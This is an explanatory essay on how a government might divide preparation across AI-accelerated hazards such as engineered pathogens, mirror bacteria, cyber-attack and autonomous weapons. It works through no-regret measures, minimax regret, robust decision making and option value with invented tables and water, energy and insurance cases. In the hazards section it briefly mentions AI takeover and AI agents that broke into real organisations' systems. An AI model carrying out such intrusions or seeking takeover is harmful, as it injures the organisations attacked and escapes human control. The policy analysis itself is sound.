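# Preparations that help whichever AI-enabled hazard arrives first

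## Preparing before it is known which dangerous technology comes first

Artificial intelligence may speed up research enough that several dangerous technologies become possible within a few years of one another. A government preparing for this has to decide how to divide a limited budget among defenses against engineered diseases, attacks on computer networks, cheap autonomous weapons, and perhaps threats nobody has described yet, without knowing which will arrive first. Spending everything on vaccines would not help if the first attack hit the power grid, but splitting the money evenly might leave too little for each defense.

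One approach is to look for no-regret preparations, which are measures whose benefits outweigh their downsides whichever of the hazards considered arrives first, even if they are not the best measures against any of them. This test is hard to meet because few measures help against both a biological virus and a computer worm.

### A century of progress in a decade

The main argument for expecting the hazards to arrive close together comes from the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) claims that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring as much technological progress in less than ten years as the last hundred years did.

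Their reasoning starts from the growth of human research effort, which is about 4% a year. The cost of running an AI system of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the stock of computers to run it on grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of such systems the world can run grows roughly 25-fold a year. This growth matters little to science while AI cannot do a researcher's job. Once the AI systems together match the human researchers, which the two expect within two decades and possibly much sooner, total research effort starts to grow at roughly the AI rate.

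More effort does not turn into progress one for one. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for two kinds of diminishing returns: discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. With both in the model, a century in a decade requires total effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, a little under one doubling a year. In their conservative case, where the largest training runs have stopped growing, effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade (5¹⁰ ≈ 10⁷). They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, to allow for experiments and equipment that thinking alone cannot hurry. That leaves a margin of a thousand. (A later passage in the paper puts the low case at ten billion-fold, which does not match; the smaller number is enough for the argument.)

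The margin looks enormous, but the allowance for experiments is a guess. A thousand times more thought does not shorten a three-year drug trial to one year. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could keep it fast even if particle physics made no progress. They add that abundant thinking would make each experiment more useful. This reply supports the claim about average progress fairly well. It gives much less reason to expect fast progress on any particular weapon, because a weapon depends on progress in its own field.

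*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the same drag with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *s* of the work must be done in sequence and can't be sped up, the whole can never go faster than 1/*s* times its old pace. The paper assumes, but does not measure, a share of 10%, which limits the speedup to tenfold. It finds this consistent with an estimate by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years. But a tenfold speedup gives ten years at best. Five years would require a sequential share of 5%, and at 20% the century of work would take at least twenty years.

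### How far AI had taken science by late 2026

The acceleration was plain in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, including this one. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's Claude model. The proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the communities behind the checking software certified it within a day.

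Machines can check proofs, but most sciences have nothing comparable. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore expects formal and theoretical fields to speed up first, while other fields wait for results to be validated. In economics, for example, two researchers ran an AI verifier over 1,000 papers written by AI agents. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, it found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them.

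Working scientists report gains far smaller than tenfold. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 of them for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, and the average respondent reported saving nearly 7 hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that means doing 40 hours' work in about 33, a speed-up of about a fifth. They also described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because physical experiments and checking now cause the delay. Even so, 98% of respondents to a survey by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, expected AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field. That study came from OpenAI and surveyed scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan, who are not a representative sample of scientists.

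Paper counts give a larger estimate of AI's effect on research, but a less reliable one. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding that researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers as others, while AI adoption narrows the range of topics studied by nearly 5%. Productive researchers may be quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not account for all of the threefold difference.

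None of this refutes MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose claim is about AI that replaces researchers rather than AI that saves them some time. Forecasts differ on how soon such AI might exist. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put a 60% chance on an AI being able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. It also reports that in August 2025 experts and practised forecasters gave only an 8 to 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) would triple by 2029. These forecasts concern different events, and the lower figures predate the results of 2026, but the range is wide enough that a government has to plan for both a decade of fast progress and an ordinary one.

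### Six hazards

MacAskill and Moorhouse list many dangers, including AI takeover, much larger nuclear arsenals and seizures of power by small groups. The six below are narrower. A hostile group or state could use any of them, or a careless laboratory could release it, and each calls for a somewhat different defence.

- Engineered pathogens are viruses or bacteria that someone has altered or built to be more dangerous than natural ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect cheaper gene synthesis to lower the skill and money this takes, and they think the worst designs could spread faster than natural diseases, resist treatment and kill nearly everyone infected.
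- Mirror bacteria would be living cells made from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. Natural immune systems, which recognise molecules largely by their shape, would have little ability to fight them.
- New chemical agents are poisons that no list of controlled substances yet names, and software that chemists use to look for drugs can also turn them up. They do not reproduce, so the harm depends on how much someone manages to make and spread.
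- Cyber-attack means breaking into computers to steal data, disable them or take control, including the computers that run hospitals and power grids. It needs no laboratory and no rare material, and in 2026 AI agents had already broken into the systems of real organisations.
- Mass-produced autonomous weapons are armed drones that find and attack targets without a human pilot. One lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, and a swarm currently costs much less than protection against it.
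- A hazard nobody has listed is the hardest to plan for, and it may be the most likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most coming technologies are ones no one has imagined, and point out that a diligent forecaster in 1925 would have missed many of the main developments of the next hundred years.

The uneven pace of research gives some hint of which dangerous technologies will come first. Work done entirely on computers should speed up before work that depends on cell cultures or factories, so cyber-attacks would probably come early. The order is still uncertain, because a single discovery can bring a weapon forward by years, and its arrival also depends on whether anyone wants to build it.

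Mathematics shows how poorly even well-informed people guess the order of discoveries. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that another million-dollar problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The well-known mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A single surprise at 10% odds is weak evidence against the forecasters. But they were working in a field with a public list of open problems and results that anyone could inspect. Weapons research has neither, so the order of its discoveries is probably harder to predict.

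### Three meanings of "no-regret"

The phrase "no-regret" is older than the worry about AI, and people use it for at least three different things.

In climate adaptation, a no-regrets measure usually means one that is worth its cost even if the climate doesn't change. Natural Resources Canada's *Appendix C*, a government glossary, defines it as having net benefits "irrespective of whether or not climate change occurs". IUCN (2022), from the international conservation union, quotes a World Bank definition that also includes futures without man-made warming. Repairing a town's leaking water mains meets this standard because it saves water in wet years as well as in droughts.

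This section uses "no-regret" in a weaker sense, to mean that a measure is worth its cost whichever hazard appears. MarineSpecies Traits Wiki's *No-regret measures* gives a similar definition, covering measures worth taking no matter which event happens. For example, a household that expects either a flood or a fire might pack an emergency bag, which would be worth the money in both cases. But the definition assumes that some hazard arrives, and if none does, the money is wasted. Anyone paying for such a measure therefore needs to estimate how likely a decade without a disaster is. A measure that is also worth its cost in ordinary years, as better hospital ventilation might be because it cuts seasonal infections, is safer to buy.

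In the strict sense, a measure has zero regret only if no other choice would have done better in any future. Decision theory defines regret as the gap between the result of the best available choice and the result of the choice made. The emergency bag does not meet this standard, because the household would rather have bought a boat in a flood or an extinguisher in a fire. Something like buying the same bag from the cheaper of two shops would meet it, since that is the better choice whatever happens. Real decisions are seldom like this, because a tool made for one job usually does that job better than a tool made for several. The bag has some regret in each future, and rules such as minimax regret exist to compare such gaps.

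Under any of these meanings, the downsides counted against a measure have to include its effects on later choices. Coastal Wiki gives the example of a sea wall that encourages people to build behind it, which leaves more of them exposed when the water rises further. It does not count a measure as no-regret if it locks in future choices.

### General capacity and its limits

Most candidates for no-regret preparation are general capacities, meaning people, equipment, institutions or legal powers that a government can use against many hazards. Examples include a laboratory with trained staff and a law that lets a minister buy emergency supplies without the usual tender. A technology-specific bet is a measure designed for one hazard and of little use against others, such as a vaccine for a single virus or a radar tuned to small drones. If that hazard arrives, the bet will usually do more good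 than a general capacity.

A defence against one particular hazard often can't be built in time if work starts only when the hazard appears. Faster science shortens the warning without equally shortening the lead time, which is the time between deciding on a measure and having it ready for use. In a thought experiment, MacAskill and Moorhouse replay the last century at ten times its speed, which leaves about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test. A defence that takes two years to build, started only at the discovery, would be ready long after the weapon. Treaties, new institutions and training can also take years, and they argue that even very capable AI would not necessarily speed these up much, though other work may be better left to later AI. A government can start building a general capacity before it knows which hazard it will be used against, which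 is an advantage even if that capacity is no better as a defence.

Many such capacities are dual use, meaning they can be used for harm as well as protection, and a tool with more uses can have more misuses. AI that searches large amounts of surveillance data could find a group preparing a biological attack, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that an authoritarian government could also use it to find dissenters.

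A measure covers several hazards when it acts on something they have in common. A good respirator filters particles out of the air, so it can work against a natural influenza virus, an engineered one or an airborne mirror bacterium, even if no one knows which is present. That is broad protection within biology, but a respirator does nothing against an explosive drone or malicious software that shuts down a hospital's computers. It protects against some chemical agents but not others, because a particle filter stops droplets and dust but lets gases through.

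Even biological hazards may not all share the feature that a common preparation relies on. Laboratories can read the genes of almost any natural organism, including one they have never seen, but their usual methods rely on natural enzymes, which do not copy mirror-image DNA.

Measures that improve the response can help against a wider range of hazards than measures aimed at a particular hazard. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour better decision-making in government partly because it would help with many challenges at once, including ones nobody has thought of. But good decisions still depend on specific preparations. A well-advised minister can order respirators or disconnect a network only if someone has already made the respirators and knows which network to disconnect.

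## Choosing by regret and robustness when probabilities are unknown

To choose between a technology-specific bet and a general capacity by expected value, a government would multiply each measure's benefit against each hazard by the probability of that hazard, add up the results, and buy the measure with the largest total. It cannot do this reliably for weapons that do not exist yet, because nobody has good probabilities for them. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this deep uncertainty, meaning that decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely future events are or which model links actions to their consequences.

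Several methods work without probabilities, or at least without a single agreed set of them. Two, minimax regret and robust decision making, have guided decisions about power stations and water supplies.

### Regret in a worked example

Write V(a, s) for the payoff of option a if future s comes about. The regret of a in that future, or how far it falls short of the best available choice, is

R(a, s) = max V(b, s) − V(a, s),

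where the maximum runs over every option b that the government could have chosen, including a itself. Under minimax regret, the government finds each option's largest regret in any future and picks the option for which this number is smallest.

The numbers in this table are invented. Each payoff is the harm a measure prevents minus what the measure costs, in arbitrary units, so doing nothing scores zero even though the hazard still causes harm.

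| Option | A pathogen comes first | A cyber hazard comes first | An unlisted hazard comes first | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen bet | 80 | −10 | −10 | 60 |
| Cyber bet | −10 | 50 | −10 | 90 |
| General capacity | 30 | 25 | 15 | 50 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

If a pathogen comes first, the pathogen bet is the best choice and yields 80, which is 50 more than general capacity yields. General capacity falls short of the best choice by 25 if a cyber hazard comes first and by nothing if the hazard is unlisted, so its largest regret is 50. The pathogen bet's largest regret is 60, because it loses 10 if a cyber hazard comes first, while the cyber bet would have gained 50. A government using minimax regret would choose general capacity, because its largest regret is the smallest in the last column.

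General capacity has a positive payoff in every column, so it is also a no-regret preparation. But if a pathogen comes first, it yields 30 when the best choice would have yielded 80. If a pathogen is likely enough, the pathogen bet is the better choice. Minimax regret doesn't take that probability into account, so a remote possibility counts as much as a near certainty.

The American statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951 to improve on Abraham Wald's earlier rule, which judges each option by its worst payoff. (Wald's rule would also select general capacity here, whose worst payoff is 15, while every other option's is zero or less.) Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, explains that under Wald's rule a single future that is terrible under every option can decide the whole comparison, even if it is unlikely and the options hardly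 differ in it. For example, if a plague would kill millions whatever the government bought, Wald's rule would rank all the options by their small differences in that plague. Regret avoids this by subtracting the loss that no available choice could have prevented.

### How an extra option reverses the choice

Now suppose someone proposes a crash pathogen programme that would yield 140 if a pathogen came first and lose 30 in each of the other two futures. Adding this option leaves the payoffs of the original four unchanged but alters most of their regrets.

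| Option | Largest regret without the crash programme | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen bet | 60 | 60 |
| Cyber bet | 90 | 150 |
| General capacity | 50 | 110 |
| Do nothing | 80 | 140 |
| Crash pathogen programme | not offered | 80 |

The pathogen bet now has the smallest maximum regret, so the government should switch to it from general capacity. Adding the crash programme as an option has reversed the government's choice between two other options, even though it does not choose the programme.

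This happens because regret compares each option with the best one available. The crash programme raises the best result in the pathogen column from 80 to 140, which adds 60 to the regret of every other option there. General capacity's regret in that column rises from 50 to 110. The pathogen bet's rises from 0 to 60, but it already had a regret of 60 in the cyber column, so its largest regret stays at 60.

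An official who wanted the pathogen bet could exploit this by proposing an extravagant pathogen programme that nobody intended to fund. Expected value is not open to the same trick, because each option's score depends only on its own payoffs. If the three futures are equally likely, general capacity averages about 23 and the pathogen bet 20, with or without the newcomer. (The crash programme itself averages about 27, so a government using equal probabilities would buy it, but the order of the other two would not change.)

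Herman Chernoff, another statistician, found this flaw within a few years of Savage's proposal. Savage stopped defending the rule and became a leading advocate of personal probabilities, numbers that express how strongly someone believes something. In the 1972 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of a rival school (Savage, 1972).

People who still use regret have a reason for tolerating the flaw. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, quote a defence from 2003, which is that decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish afterwards beside the alternatives they rejected. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) objects that sparing decision-makers discomfort is not a sound basis for a decision. That objection is fair when only a minister's reputation is at stake, but regret can also measure losses to other people. The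 50 units that general capacity gives up in the pathogen future could be lives that another programme would have saved. The size of a missed benefit is therefore worth knowing, even for someone who doesn't choose the option whose largest missed benefit is smallest.

### Two scenarios out of nineteen

Energy planners still use regret, as in *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (2025). The British case that Zachary studied shows how the rule works when the options are different amounts of one thing. In 2015 National Grid, which ran the electricity system, had to advise the government how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered 19 scenarios that differed in factors such as demand and weather.

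National Grid calculated the cost of each amount of capacity in each scenario. It counted each megawatt-hour of expected unmet demand as £17,000 and each megawatt of capacity as £49,000 a year. In any one scenario, another megawatt was therefore worth buying as long as the country would otherwise run short for more than about 2.9 hours a year (£49,000 divided by £17,000). A scenario with a cold winter required more capacity than one with low demand, and minimax regret gave a compromise of 47.8 gigawatts.

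Zachary proved that two extreme scenarios determine the answer in problems like this when the choice is a quantity on a continuous scale and each scenario's cost curve is bowl-shaped. In the British case, the two were a low-demand variant and a cold-winter variant, both minor additions to the main scenarios. National Grid could have altered the other 17 without changing the answer, as long as none became more extreme than those two. Whoever chooses which extreme scenarios to include therefore largely determines the result.

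It made little difference here, since giving all 19 scenarios equal probability led to almost the same amount, 48.0 gigawatts. Zachary attributes the agreement to the scenarios being fairly evenly spaced and having regret curves of similar shape. A government choosing between vaccines and network security has no reason to expect such agreement, because it is choosing between different things rather than adjusting the amount of one.

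### Robust decision making, step by step

In robust decision making, analysts test proposed strategies across many simulated futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed the method around 2000. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail, rather than predicting the future and then finding the best plan for it, as is usual in policy analysis.

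Lempert and colleagues describe how this worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 the agency drew up a 25-year plan to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change, so in 2007 RAND helped the agency test it.

The agency's managers and the people it served first discussed their goals, their options and what they were unsure about. They counted the plan as a failure in any future where its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The analysts then built a computer model with six uncertain factors, including the future climate, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to meet its own recycling targets.

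RAND then ran the plan through 200 combinations of assumptions, and it failed in nearly 120 of them. Nobody had established how likely each combination was, so this does not mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing. In larger problems, analysts cannot run every combination. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early climate study in which a search algorithm picked 1,611 sets of assumptions to represent a far larger number. Once analysts have a recommendation, they search the full range of assumptions again for cases that would overturn it.

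The third step was to find what the failures had in common. Costs were high only when three of the six factors combined: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain that soaked into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change cut imported water by more than expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan should have done reasonably well. The managers now had a specific set of conditions to worry about instead of climate change in general.

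They used it to revise the plan. In the new version, the agency would take the same actions at first, but every five years it would compare projected supply with demand and step in if the gap had grown too large. This change alone cut the number of failures from nearly 120 to about 30.

The last step was to compare trade-offs. The analysts ranked the plans by difficulty because they had no good figures for cost. Adding more recycling and storing more surplus water for dry years reduced the failures to 25. The agency chose this option over carrying out every improvement on the list, which would have removed almost all the failures but been the hardest to put into practice.

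Most of the improvement came from checking and adjusting, and only a little from the extra early work. This suggests that a government can gain a lot by leaving room to change its plans, but the lesson applies only partly to AI-enabled hazards. Aquifers decline over years, so a review every five years gives the agency time to react. An engineered virus could spread around the world between two such reviews, so a plan to adjust later is useful only if the warning leaves enough time to make the adjustment.

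The same publication describes a case in which a single assumption decided the answer. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurance against terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money, assuming that if it lapsed and a large attack followed, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs and found that the two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee saved money if Congress covered almost any share of those losses.

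RAND uses the method for water, energy and coastal planning, where engineers have decent models of the physical system. A government would have more trouble applying it to the hazards considered here. It could simulate thousands of outbreaks of a mirror bacterium, but every run would depend on guesses about an organism that nobody has made, and more runs would not improve them. The method might still show which guesses matter, as it did with the insurance guarantee.

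### Good enough in as many futures as possible

Robust decision making leaves the final choice to the people involved, but its developers often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that is good enough across the widest range of futures. To satisfice is to accept a good enough result instead of looking for the best one.

In the invented table, suppose that any payoff of 10 or more is good enough. General capacity passes in all three futures, each of the two bets passes in one, and doing nothing never passes. General capacity ranks first because it always does some good, which is the reason most people would give for buying it. If the government instead needs at least 40, perhaps because anything less would leave the hospitals overwhelmed, general capacity fails in every future while each bet still passes in one, so the choice of threshold can matter more than anything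 else in the analysis.

The developers of robust decision making usually define the threshold by regret, so an option is good enough if it comes close to the best one available. With this threshold, the reversal happens again. If a regret of up to 60 is acceptable, general capacity and the pathogen bet both pass in all three futures of the original table. Once the crash programme is added, only the pathogen bet passes in all three.

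Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold that does not depend on the other options. They add a reason that matters especially for large disasters. If the planet became uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, no choice would involve regret, but the result would still be a catastrophe.

They also use an analogy to elections to argue that "good enough in most futures" is a better aim than "best in most futures". Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If two versions of the combined policy are on the ballot and split its supporters evenly, the tax wins with 40% against 30% and 30%. If voters could instead approve every policy they found acceptable, most would approve both versions, and the tax would lose. Similarly, a planner who counts how often each option is best can make general capacity look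 worse by listing two slightly different versions of it. Counting how often each option is good enough avoids this, as long as the threshold for "good enough" is fixed.

### A rival to expected value, or a way of serving it?

Robust satisficing might be a practical shortcut, with expected value still the standard for a good decision and the rule helping people with limited information get reasonably close to it. A shortcut needs a record of success, and Mogensen and Thorstad find very little for long-term policy. The results of such policies are decades away, and existing evaluations mostly cover how officials use the tools and what they think of them. The frequent failures of older forecasting methods don't show that robust satisficing works better.

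The rule might instead be a rival standard for what makes a decision rational. Mogensen and Thorstad think the case for it has to rest mainly on this reading. It is appealing because a plan that is ideal under a planner's best-guess probabilities could be disastrous under others that the evidence does not rule out, and it seems unwise to ignore that.

The rival method may contain hidden probabilities. Suppose a planner counts the futures in which each option is good enough and picks the option with the highest count. The planner would get the same answer by giving every future an equal probability, scoring a good-enough result as 1 and any other as 0, and maximising expected value. The count also depends on how finely the planner divides the futures. With a threshold of 40, the pathogen bet and the cyber bet each pass once. Without any change in the hazards themselves, the planner could split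 the cyber column into attacks on hospitals and attacks on power grids. If the cyber bet works against both, it now passes twice and ranks above the pathogen bet.

A planner can count sets of probabilities instead of futures, taking every set that the evidence allows and counting those under which an option's expected result is good enough. This too faces an old objection from Savage. To say that "most" of the sets favour an option, the planner seems to need probabilities for the sets themselves, and anyone who has those can average the sets into one and use ordinary expected value.

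Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible solution. Averaging makes sense only if one of the sets is correct and the planner does not know which. If the evidence is too thin to support any single set, none is correct, and the weight attached to a set is not the probability that it is right. They are unsure how many people this will persuade, and they note that the developers of robust decision making often call probabilities "unknown", as though a correct set existed. The solution also does not work for a planner who counts futures, because exactly one future will happen.

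They draw no firm conclusion. Their arguments weaken the claim that the rule avoids probabilities more than they weaken the case for using it to check a plan. A government can reasonably use simulations to find where its preferred plan would fail without accepting that it should choose a plan by the number of failures. If it does choose that way, it should say how it divided up the futures and why it gave them equal weight.

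### The hazard that is not on the list

All these methods need a list of possible futures. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that decision rules, including those meant for deep uncertainty, start from a finished table of actions, possible states of the world and consequences. The invented table has a column for an unlisted hazard, but the numbers in that column cannot come from knowledge of the hazard. The 15 for general capacity reflects an assumption that trained people and flexible equipment would be of some use against whatever appears. Someone who doubted this could write −10 with as much justification, since a hazard might make the whole capacity useless.

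The British statistician George Barnard raised a version of this objection to Savage in a discussion published in 1962. *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces the transcript, in which Barnard argued that nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". The table does this, which makes its list formally complete, but a planner can't tell from that entry how well a stockpile of respirators would work against "something else".

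Robust decision making gives a partial answer, because its users keep adding futures and strategies as they find gaps. They can also describe a future by what goes wrong instead of by its cause. Helgeson illustrates this with Boston's water supply. Researchers set a goal of meeting demand in full with 95% reliability, then worked backwards to the combinations of temperature and rainfall that would make the system miss it. This gave them two states to plan for, too dry and wet enough, before anyone had forecast the region's climate in detail.

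A health ministry could do something similar by planning for two weeks in which hospitals have no working computers. A cyber-attack, a solar storm or perhaps a failure nobody has thought of could cause that state. The drawback, as Helgeson notes for water, is that broad categories group very different outcomes together. "A third of the nurses are ill" could describe a bad influenza season or the first month of a mirror-bacteria outbreak, and the right response to one might be useless in the other. The list would also still omit a hazard that did harm in an entirely new way.

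Mogensen and Thorstad mention another argument, which they are not sure they accept. Options that do acceptably in every future someone has thought of may be more likely to avoid catastrophe in the others. This is plausible when the unlisted hazard resembles the listed ones. General capacity might do well against both a pathogen and a cyber-attack because the roads stay open and staff can come to work in both cases, but an unlisted hazard might block the roads or keep staff at home.

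A planner can at least find out how wrong the guess would have to be to change the decision. Lempert and colleagues recommend asking what someone would have to believe to prefer another option. In the original table, minimax regret selects general capacity even if the guessed 15 becomes 500 or −50. At −50, general capacity has a regret of 50 in that column because doing nothing would have been better, but its largest regret is still 50, compared with 60 for the pathogen bet. If the crash programme is available, general capacity would have to be worth more than 100 against an unlisted hazard to regain first place, which is over three times its value against a pathogen. With the original four options and equal probabilities, the pathogen bet has a higher expected value than general capacity if the 15 falls below 5.

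The first of these results holds for almost any guess because minimax regret depends only on each option's largest regret, and in the original table none of those comes from the unlisted column. If a government used this method to buy general capacity mainly as protection against unexpected hazards, those hazards would have had no effect on its choice. To justify the purchase on those grounds, it needs evidence for the 15, and the best available evidence is probably how existing capacities have performed against hazards their builders did not plan for.

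## When to build a capacity now and when to wait

In practice, the government can often buy part of a measure now and put off the rest until it knows more, rather than buying it in full or doing without it. For example, it could train a small team of virologists this year and pay for a vaccine factory only if a dangerous pathogen appears. Economists call this a real option, meaning a right or ability, bought now, to take a larger step later if it is needed.

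### The value of being able to wait

The idea entered environmental economics in 1974 through Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a paper by Claude Henry. Both dealt with projects that nobody can undo, such as clearing a wilderness. If the benefits are uncertain and the owner will learn more by waiting, an analysis that ignores the learning overstates the project's value.

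OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives the example of a forest that could become farmland. Keeping the forest for good yields 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic material and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for now and clearing it later yields 140. Suppose also that the two outcomes are equally likely and that clearing the forest at once yields 200.

Keeping the forest for good averages 190, so clearing it at once looks better. But an owner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise, which averages 230 and beats both. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the gain from learning in a form equivalent to

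option value = E[max(keep, clear later)] − max(E[keep], E[clear later]),

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is the 230 that the owner gets by choosing after the news arrives. The second is the 190 from choosing in advance, so the option is worth 40. It can never be worth less than zero, because the owner is free to ignore the news. It is worth exactly zero if the news would not change the choice.

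Arrow and Fisher called this "quasi-option value", to distinguish it from an older idea about people's dislike of risk. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies. A firm that builds a factory cannot get its money back if prices then fall, so the lost chance to wait is part of the factory's cost. Fisher showed that the two versions are formally equivalent, although the OECD cites later work that treats them as distinct but related.

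With a dangerous technology, irreversibility is a reason both to wait and to act. A government may want to delay building a vaccine factory because it cannot recover most of the money, but people who die without the vaccine cannot be brought back, which is a reason to build now. The OECD describes the same conflict over climate change, where delay avoids spending that may prove unnecessary but lets warming continue.

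The case for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that in Arrow and Fisher's model the information arrives whether or not the project goes ahead. That assumption fits a forest, which botanists can study without clearing it. But a government that wants to know how well its laboratories would cope with an unfamiliar disease may have to build a laboratory and run exercises in it.

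The original results also covered only all-or-nothing choices or linear benefits, whereas a government can build a capacity of almost any size. Economists have disputed whether learning still favours flexibility beyond these cases. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that it usually does, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

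### Starting small or building in full

An invented example shows how the choice depends on speed. A full capacity costs 30 now and prevents 80 of loss if the hazard comes. A small one costs 10 now, and the government spends another 20 to expand it if the hazard comes. The expansion starts late, so it prevents only 60. If p is the chance that the hazard comes during the planning period, the average values are:

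- Full capacity: 80p − 30
- Small capacity: (60 − 20)p − 10 = 40p − 10

Doing nothing scores zero and is the best choice when p is below 0.25. The small capacity is best from 0.25 to 0.5, and the full capacity is best above 0.5. Compared with building in full, starting small saves 20 if the hazard never comes and gives up 20 of protection if it does, so the two are equal when p is 0.5.

Now suppose the hazard develops faster and the late expansion prevents only 45. The small capacity is then worth 25p − 10, and it is never the best choice. The government should do nothing if p is below 0.375 and build in full if p is higher.

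| Chance of the hazard | Full capacity | Small capacity, slow hazard | Small capacity, fast hazard | Best choice, slow hazard | Best choice, fast hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −14 | −2 | −5 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.3 | −6 | 2 | −2.5 | Small | Nothing |
| 0.4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | Small | Full |
| 0.6 | 18 | 14 | 5 | Full | Full |

Faster research strengthens the case for committing early, because a response that starts late loses much of its value. At a chance of 0.4, a government that would have started small should now build in full. But at 0.3 it should drop the measure, because the cheap version no longer works well enough and the full version costs too much. Faster research may also raise p by bringing more hazards within the planning period, which would be a further reason to build.

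Minimax regret gives a similar answer without using p. With the slow hazard, the largest regret is 20 for starting small, 30 for building in full and 50 for doing nothing, so the rule selects starting small. With the fast hazard, the largest regret for starting small rises to 35, so the rule selects building in full.

A general capacity has an advantage in this calculation because several hazards could bring it into use. Suppose there are three independent hazards, each with a chance of 0.2. A small capacity that works against only one of them isn't worth buying. The chance that at least one of the three comes is about 0.49, so a small capacity that worked equally well against all of them would be worth about 9.5, even if the government used it only once. (Few measures work equally well against three hazards, so this is a generous assumption.)

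### Leaving work to later AI

Another reason to wait is that better AI might do the work faster and more cheaply. If AI cut the cost of expanding the small capacity from 20 to 5, and the expansion still prevented 60, starting small would be the best choice for any p between about 0.18 and 0.8. But if the hazard also sped up, so that the expansion prevented only 45, the savings would be cancelled out and the small capacity would again be worth 40p − 10.

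*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the view that nearly all work except making AI safe can wait for later AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this in some cases. If AI will soon greatly speed up drug discovery, a chemist searching for new drugs by hand today makes a difference mainly in the years before that AI arrives. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, though they would still like a few people to become experts in it.

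They think other work cannot wait because the danger may arrive before the AI that could deal with it. They include highly destructive technologies, and so most of the six hazards, in this group. For example, a model that can help someone design a pathogen may appear some time before one that can organise a country's defence against it.

Some opportunities also close early. Governments are now settling norms and laws on autonomous weapons that could affect how many armed drones countries build later. Agreements to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will lead in AI. Until then, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to share.

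Long lead times are the other obstacle, as with the treaties and training mentioned earlier. Officials would also need time to learn to use advanced AI and to trust its advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest doing work now that would make later AI useful sooner, such as collecting specialised data to train it on and removing procurement rules that would keep it out of government. Gaining even a few months could matter when progress is very rapid. This work resembles the small capacity in the example, since a modest early effort makes a larger response possible later.

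### The case for radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should do much more to keep their options open on AI regulation. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now while building the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear.

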